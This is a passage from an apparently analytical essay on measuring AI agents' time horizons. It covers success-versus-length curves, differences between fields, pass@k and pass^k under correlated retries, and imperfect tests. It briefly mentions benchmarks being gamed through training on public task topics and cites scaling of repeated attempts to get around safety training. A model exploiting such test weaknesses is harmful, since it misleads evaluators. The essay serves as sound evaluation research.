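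Other 2026 experiments show that accuracy does not always decline. *LEAD* (2026), which had models predict several moves ahead in a checkers puzzle, reports that o4-mini became less accurate with each further move, while GPT-5.2 stayed stable if its first move was right. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a small model that carried exact numbers through 196 dependent tool calls on several different inputs. At 99% accuracy per call, it would have had a 14% chance of doing so on any one input.

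*Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model that predicts what a program will do. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps when it had to recall each operation itself, but was still 90% at 128 steps when it was given the correct operation at every step. Much of the decline therefore came from losing track of the sequence of operations.

Steps are harder to count in an agent's work, because an agent with a command line could complete the entire running sum with one short program. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) limited how many times agents could issue commands and read the results. In four automatically generated collections, 94% of the solved tasks needed no more than three such turns.

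Huang and colleagues built tasks in several parts, each depending on the results of the one before. None of the six models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed half of the 105 tasks. The parts involve different work, so these results cannot show whether length alone raises the chance of failure at each step.

### A rising hazard within tasks and a falling one across them

In most of these experiments, the hazard within a run stays level or rises. It rises most clearly in small models and in long answers written without tools. For the largest models, it stayed nearly level over 100 turns when their history contained no errors. Only the grid puzzle suggests a falling hazard, and lucky guesses could explain the fall. Few experiments have followed the newest agents step by step.

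This is compatible with the falling hazard in METR's results, because a pooled hazard can fall even if the hazard rises within every task. Suppose equal numbers of hard, medium and easy tasks have 50% horizons of 1, 8 and 64 hours, respectively, and all have a κ of 1.5. The table gives the hazards per hour.

| Human time | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks | Average success | Pooled hazard |
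|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 82% | 0.23 |
| 8 hours | 2.9 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 49% | 0.05 |
| 64 hours | 8.3 | 0.37 | 0.016 | 17% | 0.016 |

Between 1 and 64 hours, the hazard rises eightfold for each kind of task, but the pooled hazard falls by a factor of 14 because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. The average success rates are close to the invented agent's.

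Zhao proved that a logistic curve with slope β can come from tasks whose hazards follow a Weibull curve with any κ of at least β. So with the invented agent's slope of 0.77, the hazard within each task could fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply.

Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard is constant or rises within each task. If it is constant, two attempts at a six-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a 12-hour task with the same hazard. The invented agent should then succeed on both six-hour attempts 37% of the time, the same as its success rate at 12 hours. If the hazard rises, the second six hours of a 12-hour task are riskier than the first, so the agent should succeed on two six-hour attempts more often than on one 12-hour attempt.

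Zhao made this comparison with METR's data, using pairs of runs from different batches. In the older task collection, all five leading models succeeded on both runs more often than a constant hazard would allow. In the newer collection, three of the five models with enough data did too. But when Zhao restricted the analysis to tasks that people had been timed on and included all pairs of runs, the result was inconclusive for all ten leading models in the newer collection.

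Even a clear result could mean either that the agent becomes more error-prone as it works or that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as risky for agents from the start. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several points, which would show how the risk changes as that task gets longer.

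## How the curve differs between kinds of work

In the experiments with repeated steps, AI models could sustain some operations for much longer than others. The differences between fields of work are even larger. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of six hacking exercises on every attempt, though each takes an expert more than eight hours. On the real-world computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the same model fully completed only six of the 25 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes.

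Kwa and Cheng compared fields for METR in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). According to METR, the other fields showed similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons. The growth rates are probably more reliable than the levels, because METR estimated human times in this comparison using rules of thumb specific to each benchmark, as Liu, Gala and colleagues point out in *BRIDGE* (2026).

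### Horizons outside METR's tasks

One AI model can have very different horizons even in neighbouring technical fields. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks and about 38 hours on WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems. On a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks from Lyptus Research, its horizon is about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

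The WeirdML figure depends on guesses about how long the tasks take people. The benchmark's author could not afford to time people, so *WeirdML time horizons* uses four AI models' estimates, which sometimes differed more than tenfold. The author's own estimates for three of the tasks were three to eight times shorter than the AI models'. Scaling all the times down to match would put the horizon of Opus 4.6 between about 5 and 13 hours, close to METR's figure, though the author suspects the agreement is a coincidence.

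Horizon estimates for offensive cybersecurity depend heavily on how they are measured. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks, with tasks ranging from one-line terminal commands to contest problems lasting up to 25 hours. The best AI models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software at the time. The time humans needed for a task predicted AI success fairly well, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of how much knowing task length improves a logistic fit) between 0.25 and 0.40.

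That horizon is out of date. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes 3.2 hours for the best models in the Lyptus study, about 32 times as long. But Opus 4.6 was released only ten months after Peters's best model. Peters found that the horizon doubles about every five months, so progress would account for a factor of four. Much of the remaining factor of eight probably comes from differences between the studies.

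Peters gave each AI model one attempt and at most 25 tool calls, and estimated most human times with AI assistance. For the hardest problems, the human time was usually that of the first team to solve them in an international contest, and such teams are much faster than the professionals METR hires. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) similarly fitted a horizon to a live hacking contest using the times of the top 1% of human teams. If the reference group takes a tenth as long on every task, the horizon shrinks to a tenth and the slope stays the same. If the group's advantage is greater on hard problems, the range of human times also narrows, which makes the curve steeper.

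An agent's success rate also depends on how many tokens (word fragments) it can read and write. AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons. When tests in two fields use different token budgets, the difference between their success curves is therefore partly due to the budgets.

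On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, 19%, 17% and 5% of tasks in the next three length groups, and 0% of tasks of roughly three to six hours. It therefore has no 50% horizon within the range of the tasks. The decline is clear, but 15 completed tasks out of 108 are too few to estimate its slope reliably.

### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

Software and hacking are a small part of what people do at work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of tasks, drawn from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. The researchers kept tasks for which GPT-4 judged that AI could save at least 10% of the time, and used GPT-5 to turn them into self-contained scenarios of about 150 words. They collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 AI models released between June 2023 and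 August 2025.

People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to each scenario on a scale from 1 to 9 and estimated how long the task would take a person. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The final data contain more than 60,000 ratings covering 6,648 tasks, half of which would take a person more than 2.75 hours.

AI models reached a score of 7 in 60% of cases, and the time a task takes a human made little difference. On the fitted curve, the success rate is 63% for one-hour tasks and 54% for 24-hour tasks. If every hour of a task carried the same risk of failure, a 54% success rate over 24 hours would require about 97% on a single hour. The fitted rate for one-hour tasks is only 63%, so most of the failures must come from something other than length.

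The size of the slope depends on the increase in task length over which it is measured. Mertens and colleagues measure the fall in the log odds of success for each tenfold increase in human time, while Nguyen and Fithian write METR's formula with the fall per doubling. The β used so far is based on the natural logarithm, so converting to it means dividing a slope per tenfold increase by 2.3 and a slope per doubling by 0.69. The survey's slope of 0.27 becomes a β of 0.12. Mertens and colleagues also refitted METR's 2025 data and got a slope of 1.08, or a β of 0.47. That β is lower than those of most individual agents, presumably because the refit pools models of very different ability.

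The success rate of the leading AI models of mid-2024 fell from 67% on six-minute tasks to 44% on five-day tasks. Over the same range of lengths, the hypothetical agent's would fall from 96% to 9%.

Mertens and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that AI automation arrives as a "crashing wave". With a steep curve, AI can quickly go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them. A flat curve that gradually moves upward is more like a rising tide, with results improving on short and long tasks together. In the survey, newer models had almost the same slope as older ones and did better at every length. Larger models had a steeper slope than smaller ones (0.32 against 0.23 per tenfold increase), so their advantage was greatest on short tasks.

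### How much of the flatness is real

Subject area alone does not explain why the survey's curve is flatter than METR's. For computer and mathematical occupations, the closest match to METR's tasks, the survey's slope was 0.29 per tenfold increase in task length, close to the overall 0.27. METR's very short tasks don't explain the difference either, since removing them only lowered METR's slope from 1.08 to 0.99.

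The more important difference is probably what the AI had to do. Unlike METR's agents, the AI models in the survey wrote one short answer for each task, whether it would take a person ten minutes or three days, and the scenario already contained the necessary information. A person might spend much of the three days gathering that information. In that case, human time describes the task as people do it at work better than the task the AI attempted.

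Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the times would have to be off by a median factor of 5.5 to reduce METR's slope to theirs, which they consider implausible. Barry estimated that 80% of METR's human times were within a factor of three. The survey's times are probably less accurate because they are individual workers' estimates, but a typical error of a factor of 5.5 would still be very large.

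Errors in the ratings have a similar effect, which the simulation leaves out. If one judgement in five is wrong at random, a true success rate of 95% appears as 77% and a true rate of 5% appears as 23%. Near 50%, this makes the slope 40% shallower. Disagreement on this scale is plausible, because maintainers in METR's code review study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged. Rating errors alone would have to affect about three judgements in eight to reduce METR's slope to the survey's, but the two kinds of error compound, so each could be smaller. The survey's true slope is probably steeper than 0.12 but still much shallower than METR's.

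### What a nearly flat curve does to a horizon

The survey's fitted curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours, which is longer than over 90% of the survey's tasks. Its 80% horizon is about two and a half seconds, far shorter than any meaningful office task. The 50% horizon is therefore about 140,000 times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with six times for the invented agent.

Neither number is a useful guide to what the AI can do. The AI fails at more than a third of one-hour jobs, but a manager who heard "100 hours" would expect it to do well on them.

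The horizon also moves a long way when success changes slightly. Suppose that two curves both give 60% success on a task of 2.75 hours, the median length in the survey. One has the survey's slope and the other has the invented agent's. Now move each curve up or down without changing its slope:

| Success on a 2.75-hour task | 50% horizon, survey's slope (β = 0.117) | 50% horizon, invented agent's slope (β = 0.77) |
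|---|---|---|
| 54% | 11 h | 3 h 25 min |
| 57% | 31 h | 4 h |
| 60% | 88 h | 4 h 40 min |
| 63% | 262 h | 5 h 30 min |

A change of three percentage points in the success rate multiplies or divides the horizon by about three on the flat curve, but changes it by less than 20% on the steep one. The horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the AI's success rate falls to 50%. When the success rate falls slowly with length, a small change in it therefore moves the horizon a long way. In general, raising the log odds of success by d at every length multiplies the horizon by e^(d/β), so the same improvement has a much larger effect when β is small.

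The survey itself contains a more dramatic example, in which only the required quality changes and the AI models and their answers stay the same. If an answer has to match the quality of an average worker's (a rating of 8), overall success drops from 60% to just under 50%, and the 50% horizon drops from about 100 hours to about two and a half. If the answer has to be better than an average worker's, success is 27% and the formula gives a horizon of a fraction of a second.

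Doubling times have the same problem. Among leading models in the survey, the task length at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's figures for the same period. But success at a fixed length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points over a year. With the same rate of improvement in log odds, a curve with the slope refitted from METR's data would give a doubling time of about nine and a half months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rate at a fixed length, which is the better measure when the curve is this flat.

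Some occupations may not have a horizon. In about half of the 22 job families, the slope of success against task length was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For legal work, success averaged 49.8% and the fitted curve rose slightly with length, so the "50% horizon" would be the length above which AI succeeds more than half the time. The estimate is too uncertain to show that AI does better on longer legal tasks.

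### Why slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues derive the slope from the number of steps that depend on one another. Suppose that a task of human time T contains

N = N₀ × T^γ

critical steps, where N₀ sets the number in a task of unit length and γ determines how quickly the number grows. An AI model can complete some number of steps, B, before its first fatal error, and it succeeds if B is at least N. B varies from task to task. If its logarithm follows a logistic distribution with spread σ, the success curve is logistic and its slope is γ/σ.

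If γ is 1, a task twice as long has twice as many critical steps. If γ is 1/4, a task has to be 16 times as long to have twice as many, and the slope is a quarter as steep. That difference would be enough to explain why the survey's slope is shallower than the one refitted from METR's data. A larger σ also flattens the curve, because success then depends more on which task the AI gets and less on the number of steps. The data can't separate these two explanations, since the fit estimates only the ratio of γ to σ.

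*InteractiveWorld* (2026) measures task length in steps by counting the actions in a reference solution. Across 120 tasks in six families, the average success rate of eight AI models fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks in a family to the longest (95% interval, 29 to 58 points). This fits the idea that additional steps matter more than additional human time. According to the paper, however, longer tasks may also require more searching or stricter safety constraints, so the number of steps may not explain the whole drop.

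Tasks can also take people longer because there is more to read. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that AI systems can quickly retrieve information from texts that would take most people days to read. Suppose two tasks each require an hour of analysis, but the first also requires an hour of reading and the second nine hours. The second takes a person ten hours instead of two, but an AI that reads both texts reliably may be hardly more likely to fail it. In a collection where long tasks are long mostly because of reading, success rates would fall slowly as tasks get longer, and the horizon would be long.

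Other tasks take people a long time because they need one hard insight. The WeirdML analysis compares a problem that requires a brilliant idea and a little code with one that requires a lot of routine code. Both might take a person the same time, but an AI would presumably find the second much easier. This could explain why GPT-5 had shorter time horizons at pass marks of 90% or 95% than at 25% or 50%, even though the estimated human times were longer for the higher marks. The curve is flatter when both kinds of problem appear at every length, and steeper when the long tasks mostly need insight and the short ones mostly need routine code.

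Errors in human time flatten the measured slope more when tasks span a narrower range of lengths. In a simple approximation, they multiply the slope by V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true log times and E is the variance of the errors. With errors of the size Barry estimated for METR and a true slope of 0.77, the measured slope would be about 0.68 if about two thirds of the tasks were within a factor of ten of the typical length, and about 0.30 if they were within a factor of two. METR's collection, which runs from seconds to 30 hours, is therefore much less vulnerable to these errors than *OSWorld 2.0*, where most tasks take between 45 minutes and three hours and the annotators chose from broad time ranges.

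How researchers select tasks can make the slope steeper or flatter. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks that AI could speed up, as judged by GPT-4, and scenarios that an AI could complete, as judged by GPT-5. If these filters removed more of the hard long tasks than the hard short ones, they made the curve flatter. The short tasks in Peters's study were mostly terminal commands, and Peters (2025) acknowledges in *Extending cyber task horizons* that all the longer ones came from hacking contests. The fitted slope therefore partly measures the difference between typing a command and solving a contest puzzle.

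Liu and colleagues avoid timing people on each new benchmark. They estimate each task's latent difficulty, much as Nguyen and Fithian do, and convert it into human time using the relationship in METR's data, where the two are closely linked (R² = 0.81). Applying this method to four other benchmarks, they found a doubling time of about six months. But the method assumes that tasks AI models often fail are long. In the occupational survey, where AI models fail more than a third of one-hour tasks, it would overestimate how long many short jobs take. Their results for GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, are therefore harder to trust than their results for software.

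## How repeated attempts change the curve

A success curve shows an agent's chance of completing a task in one attempt. Running an agent again takes only computing power, so a user can let it try a task eight times and keep the best result. But for other uses, such as handling refunds, an agent has to get the same request right every time.

Researchers have a score for each situation. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed, and Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed it for work such as customer service. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

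pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) and a 0.4% chance of succeeding every time (pass^8). The two names are easy to confuse. For example, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) quotes a *τ-bench* result for eight successes in a row as "pass@8".

Evaluators usually estimate both scores by counting groups of runs. If an agent passes three of six runs, those runs form 15 possible pairs. Three pairs contain two passes and three contain two failures, so pass^2 is 3/15, or 20%, and pass@2 is 12/15, or 80%. Putting the observed 50% into the formulas would instead give 25% and 75%. Those estimates are biased because a success rate measured on six runs is partly luck.

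### What retries add on each curve

If each attempt has an 8.3% chance of success, eight independent attempts have a 50% chance of at least one success. The best-of-8 horizon (the 50% horizon when any success in eight attempts counts) is therefore the task length at which single attempts succeed 8.3% of the time. The exponential, Weibull and logistic curves differ most at such low success rates. The table shows the invented agent's best-of-k horizon on each curve.

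| Independent attempts | Exponential | Weibull (κ = 0.63) | Logistic (β = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 h | 6 h | 6 h |
| 2 | 11 h | 15 h | 19 h |
| 4 | 16 h | 28 h | 52 h |
| 8 | 22 h | 45 h | 134 h |
| 64 | 39 h | 117 h | about 2,070 h |

Giving an agent eight attempts at each task multiplies its horizon by 3.6 if the hazard is constant, by 7.5 on the Weibull curve and by 22 on the logistic curve.

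A general rule follows from what happens on very long tasks. When success is rare, two attempts hardly ever both succeed, so k attempts have about k times the chance of one. On the exponential curve this gives

k × 2^(−t/h) = 2^(−(t − h log₂ k)/h)

which is the original curve moved to the right by log₂ k half-lives. Eight attempts add three half-lives, or 18 hours for the invented agent, and another eight add only one more. The best-of-8 horizon in the table is slightly less than 6 + 18 hours because, at a 50% success rate, some groups of eight contain more than one success.

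On a power-law tail, the same step gives

k × (t/h)^(−β) = (t / (h × k^(1/β)))^(−β)

so the curve stretches by a factor of k^(1/β) instead of shifting. For the invented agent, every doubling of the number of attempts multiplies the horizon by about 2.4, and eight attempts multiply it by 15. The 50% horizon grows even more, by a factor of 22, because the logistic curve falls more slowly around six hours than it does in its tail. The Weibull curve lies between the two: k attempts add log₂ k to (t/h)^κ.

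The hypothetical agent would need five attempts at a 60-hour task to have an even chance of at least one success under the logistic curve, 14 under the Weibull and 710 under the exponential.

The order changes when every attempt has to succeed. With a constant hazard (the exponential curve), eight 45-minute tasks carry the same total risk as one six-hour task, so the agent has a 50% chance of eight successes in a row at 45 minutes. For the same 50% chance, tasks can be only 16 minutes long on the logistic curve and 13 minutes on the Weibull. Both curves predict more failures on short tasks than the exponential does, and the risk of a failure accumulates over eight attempts.

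### When attempts succeed and fail together

All these gains assume that attempts at the same task succeed or fail independently. At the other extreme, the agent always solves half of the six-hour tasks and never solves the rest. Its best-of-8 horizon is still six hours, as is the length at which it solves half of the tasks on all eight attempts.

The beta-binomial formula covers the cases in between. It assumes that the agent's success rates on individual tasks of one length follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with mean p. The correlation between two attempts at the same task, ρ, is 0 if every task has the same success rate and 1 if the agent always or never solves each task. The chance that all k attempts fail is the product, for j from 0 to k − 1, of

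((1 − p)(1 − ρ) + jρ) / ((1 − ρ) + jρ)

Each factor is the chance that an attempt fails given that all earlier attempts failed. The factors rise toward 1 because each failure makes it more likely that the agent can't do the task. If p is 50% and ρ is 0.7, the second attempt fails 85% of the time if the first did, and the eighth fails 97% of the time if the first seven did. Eight attempts raise the success rate from 50% to 69%.

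The next table applies the formula to the invented agent, with the same ρ at every length.

| Correlation ρ | Six-hour tasks with the same result in six runs | Best-of-8 horizon, exponential | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 22 h | 45 h | 134 h |
| 0.3 | 25% | 15 h | 27 h | 47 h |
| 0.7 | 66% | 10 h | 13 h | 16 h |
| 1 | 100% | 6 h | 6 h | 6 h |

METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 all succeeded or all failed on about two thirds of tasks near its horizon, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.7. At that value, eight attempts multiply the hypothetical agent's horizon by 1.6 to 2.6, depending on the curve. The estimate of ρ comes from one agent and from rounded fractions, but it is far above both 0, which would mean independent attempts, and the 0.1 that Barry assumed in the beta-binomial fit for METR. With a ρ of 0.1, six runs would all have the same outcome on only 9% of tasks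 at the horizon.

The similar correlation in Nguyen and Fithian's fit covers only the agreement between runs that ability and difficulty don't explain. The benefit of retrying depends on the total agreement, because another attempt is just as likely to fail when the task is hard for every agent.

Some evidence supports using one ρ for short and long tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou ran ten open models three times each on 396 tasks, which they sorted by estimated human time. For the four strongest models, the variance in success rate between tasks was 2.4 to 2.6 times as high for tasks over 30 minutes as for shorter ones. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as a sign of capability, but a fixed ρ would also produce an increase, because the variance would be proportional to p(1 − p), which rises as success drops from near 100% toward 50%. MiniMax M2.5's average success rate dropped from 93.9% on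 the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones. With a fixed ρ, that drop predicts a ratio of 2.4, compared with the measured 2.6.

Dependence between attempts makes the rule for power-law tails particularly unreliable, because differences between tasks may have produced the tail. In the earlier example, each task has a constant hazard and the hazards follow an exponential distribution, so the average is a logistic curve with a slope of 1. If attempts were independent, eight of them would stretch the tail by a factor of 8 and the 50% horizon by a factor of 11. But attempts at the same task share the same hazard, so eight of them stretch the tail by only 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8, or 2.7, and the horizon by 3.7. A slowly falling success curve is therefore not enough to show that retries are worthwhile.

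*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in mathematics problems and in attempts to get around AI models' safety training. The failure rate on any one problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across all the problems fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, because a small group of very hard problems accounted for more and more of the remaining failures.

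If success rates follow a beta distribution, the average failure rate after k attempts eventually falls as k^(−α), where α is p(1 − ρ)/ρ. For the invented agent on six-hour tasks, with ρ = 0.7, α is about 0.21, so each doubling of attempts removes 14% of the remaining failures. Going from 50% to 90% success would take about 1,600 attempts, compared with four if the attempts were independent. On 24-hour tasks, each doubling would remove only 7%.

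Those last figures depend on how many tasks have very low success rates, which a few runs per task aren't enough to measure. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all of its first six attempts, but a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight more. Schaeffer and colleagues can count the problems below the lowest success rate their runs can detect, but they don't know the exact success rates of those problems. They therefore fit a distribution that puts the same share of problems below that limit, and use it to predict the effect of further attempts.

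### Recognising the successful attempt

An agent that succeeds once in eight attempts also produces seven failures, so its user needs a way to identify the success. A proof checker can do this almost perfectly. Software tests, AI judges and hurried reviewers all make mistakes, and accepting wrong work does more harm than rejecting correct work.

Suppose a test accepts correct work with probability s and wrong work with probability f, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. The chance that the accepted work is correct is

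ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

This formula does not include the number of attempts, so more retries cannot raise the success rate above this limit. If the test accepts all correct work and 10% of wrong work, the limit on the invented agent's logistic curve is 91% for six-hour tasks, 77% for 24-hour tasks and 63% for 60-hour tasks. It falls to 50% at 118 hours, compared with 134 hours for eight attempts with a perfect test. If the test accepts 25% of wrong work, the limit falls to 50% at 36 hours.

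If a test never accepts wrong work, rejecting half of the correct work only doubles the number of attempts needed. But if the test sometimes accepts wrong work, each correct solution it rejects gives the agent another chance to submit a wrong one that passes. In the six-hour example, rejecting half of the correct work lowers the limit from 91% to 83%. Dependence between attempts makes the problem worse, because on a task the agent can never solve, more attempts only add chances for wrong work to pass.

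Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested repeated attempts on short programming problems. They generated at least 200 solutions per problem on one benchmark and 50 on another, used each benchmark's original tests to select solutions, and then checked those with much more thorough tests. Weaker models more often produced wrong code that passed the original tests. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

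Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they ignored the cost of computing. When the penalty was above 1, the best number was sometimes zero. The models are now old and the problems are short, but the limit on useful attempts follows from the arithmetic and applies to any agent whose solutions are checked by an imperfect test.

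Newer tests for agents have errors too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in a set of tests for coding agents, including 24 that rejected correct work and two that accepted wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the AI model.

Without a test to identify correct answers, a user can take the most common answer or have a reward model (an AI model trained to score answers) choose one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that both methods stop improving at success rates well below pass@k. One reason is that correct answers can be rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and on many problems the correct answer appeared too rarely to win a majority vote. Voting is also hard to apply to an agent's work because two correct programs may share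 little text.

### Measured results

The *τ-bench* study was an early test of how consistently agents succeed when they repeat a task. A language model played customers of an online shop, and an agent had to change the shop's database correctly while following the shop's rules. On 115 tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time in a single attempt, but it succeeded in all eight attempts at the same task under 25% of the time. If every task had the same 61% success rate and the attempts were independent, it would have succeeded in all eight only about 2% of the time, a much steeper drop than the one measured.

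*SWE-agent* (2024) reports how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, for an early coding agent that used GPT-4 to fix real software problems. One attempt solved 17.9% of the problems, and at least one of two attempts solved 23.9%. Those two figures imply a ρ of about 0.6. With that value, the beta-binomial formula predicts 33% after six attempts, close to the measured 32.7%. If the attempts had been independent, each with the average success rate, the figure would have been 69%.

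RE-Bench, also from 2024, shows how the average success rate can overstate the benefit of retries. The note for METR lists four RE-Bench problems that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always solve, with success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. If each problem had the average rate of 25%, the chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts would be 90%. At the listed rates, that chance would average only 70% across the four, because retries would not help with the first problem.

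Two larger studies report both scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 AI models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. An attempt at one of these tasks passed only if it made all the required changes to the database and no others. The last column of the table below gives the ρ that makes the beta-binomial formula match the measured chance of at least one success.

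| Agent | Attempts (k) | One attempt | At least one in k | All k | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in SWE-agent | 6 | 17.9% | 32.7% | – | 0.6 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.6 |
| Devstral-2 | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 0.8 |

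Most of these values are close to the estimate for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. However, each benchmark pools tasks of different lengths, which raises the correlation, so the values do not measure quite the same quantity as that estimate.

Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same success rate on one attempt, but Kimi-K3's results vary much more when it repeats a task. In 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, Kimi-K3 had both successes and failures on 408 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did on only 129. Kimi-K3 is the better choice when someone can check the results and try again, since it failed all 20 attempts on just 31 tasks. GPT-6 Astra is better for work that must go right every time, since it succeeded in all 20 attempts on more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3.

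The high pass@20 scores overstate what retries would achieve in a real business. Li and colleagues restored the database before every attempt, but a company can't always take back a refund sent to the wrong customer. They also found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the database, so a user could not have told from the agent's final message that these attempts had failed.

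### Comparing best-of-k scores with single-attempt horizons

METR bases its horizons on the success rate of a single run, not on the best of its six runs per task. A best-of-8 horizon measures the agent together with seven more attempts and a way of choosing between them. If the evaluator chose using the benchmark's hidden scoring, the horizon is an upper limit that users without that scoring may not reach.

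Mixing the two kinds of horizon can distort a trend considerably. On the logistic curve with a ρ of 0.7, eight attempts multiply the invented agent's horizon by 2.6, which equals about five months of progress at the late-2026 doubling time of 3.6 months. If the attempts were independent, the gain would equal 16 months of progress.

Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark on RE-Bench at people's average score. Comparing an agent's best score from eight attempts with that mark favors the agent over people, because the best of eight people would also beat the average.

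Comparisons between agents are fair only if the total cost is the same. For example, eight attempts by one agent could be compared with one attempt by a more expensive agent, or with a single run that has eight times the token budget. METR counts a run as one attempt even if the agent tries and tests several solutions within it, so the agent's time horizon already includes some of the benefit of retrying.

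Estimating a single-attempt score reliably also takes several runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score on all 500 problems differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Scores still varied when they set the models to always choose the most likely next token. A gain of two or three points from one run to another may therefore be due to chance. Publishing the number of passes on each task, as METR does in its raw data, lets readers estimate both pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of runs.

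## Why few long tasks leave the curves hard to tell apart

The three curves for the invented agent differ most for tasks that take a person a day or more. At 24 hours, the logistic curve predicts 25% success, the Weibull 19% and the exponential (half-life) curve 6%. METR has very few tasks that long.

### How many long tasks there are

Of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 collection, 31 take people 8 hours or more, five take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. The 2025 collection had only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more. Although the number of these long tasks more than doubled, the number on which METR had timed people fell from six to five.

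According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took contractors 8 hours or less. Those tasks were long enough in March 2025, when the best agent had a horizon of about an hour. But *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading agents of 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on the same subjects, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other datasets. That evidence supports the growth rate, but it doesn't help determine the shape of any one agent's curve.

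Suppose the invented agent attempts five 24-hour tasks and solves one. The chance of exactly one success is 39% under the logistic curve, 41% under the Weibull and 24% under the exponential. An evaluator who started with no preference among the curves would still have almost none after seeing this result.

### What the shortage does to the intervals

METR's move to the larger collection shows how much long tasks matter for the strongest agents. The table lists 50% horizons in minutes, their 95% confidence intervals, and the ratio of each interval's upper bound to its lower bound.

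| Agent | 170 tasks | Ratio | 228 tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 3.4 | 60 (32–106) | 3.3 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 3.4 | 121 (74–201) | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 4.1 | 214 (117–480) | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 11.5 | 320 (170–729) | 4.3 |

The intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 hardly narrowed, because the older collection already had tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons. The additional long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 far more.

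The improvement didn't last. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimate of 12 hours has an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, with the upper end more than 12 times the lower. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the collection that take longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. A fit needs failures to establish where an agent's abilities end, and Opus 4.6 had few clear ones.

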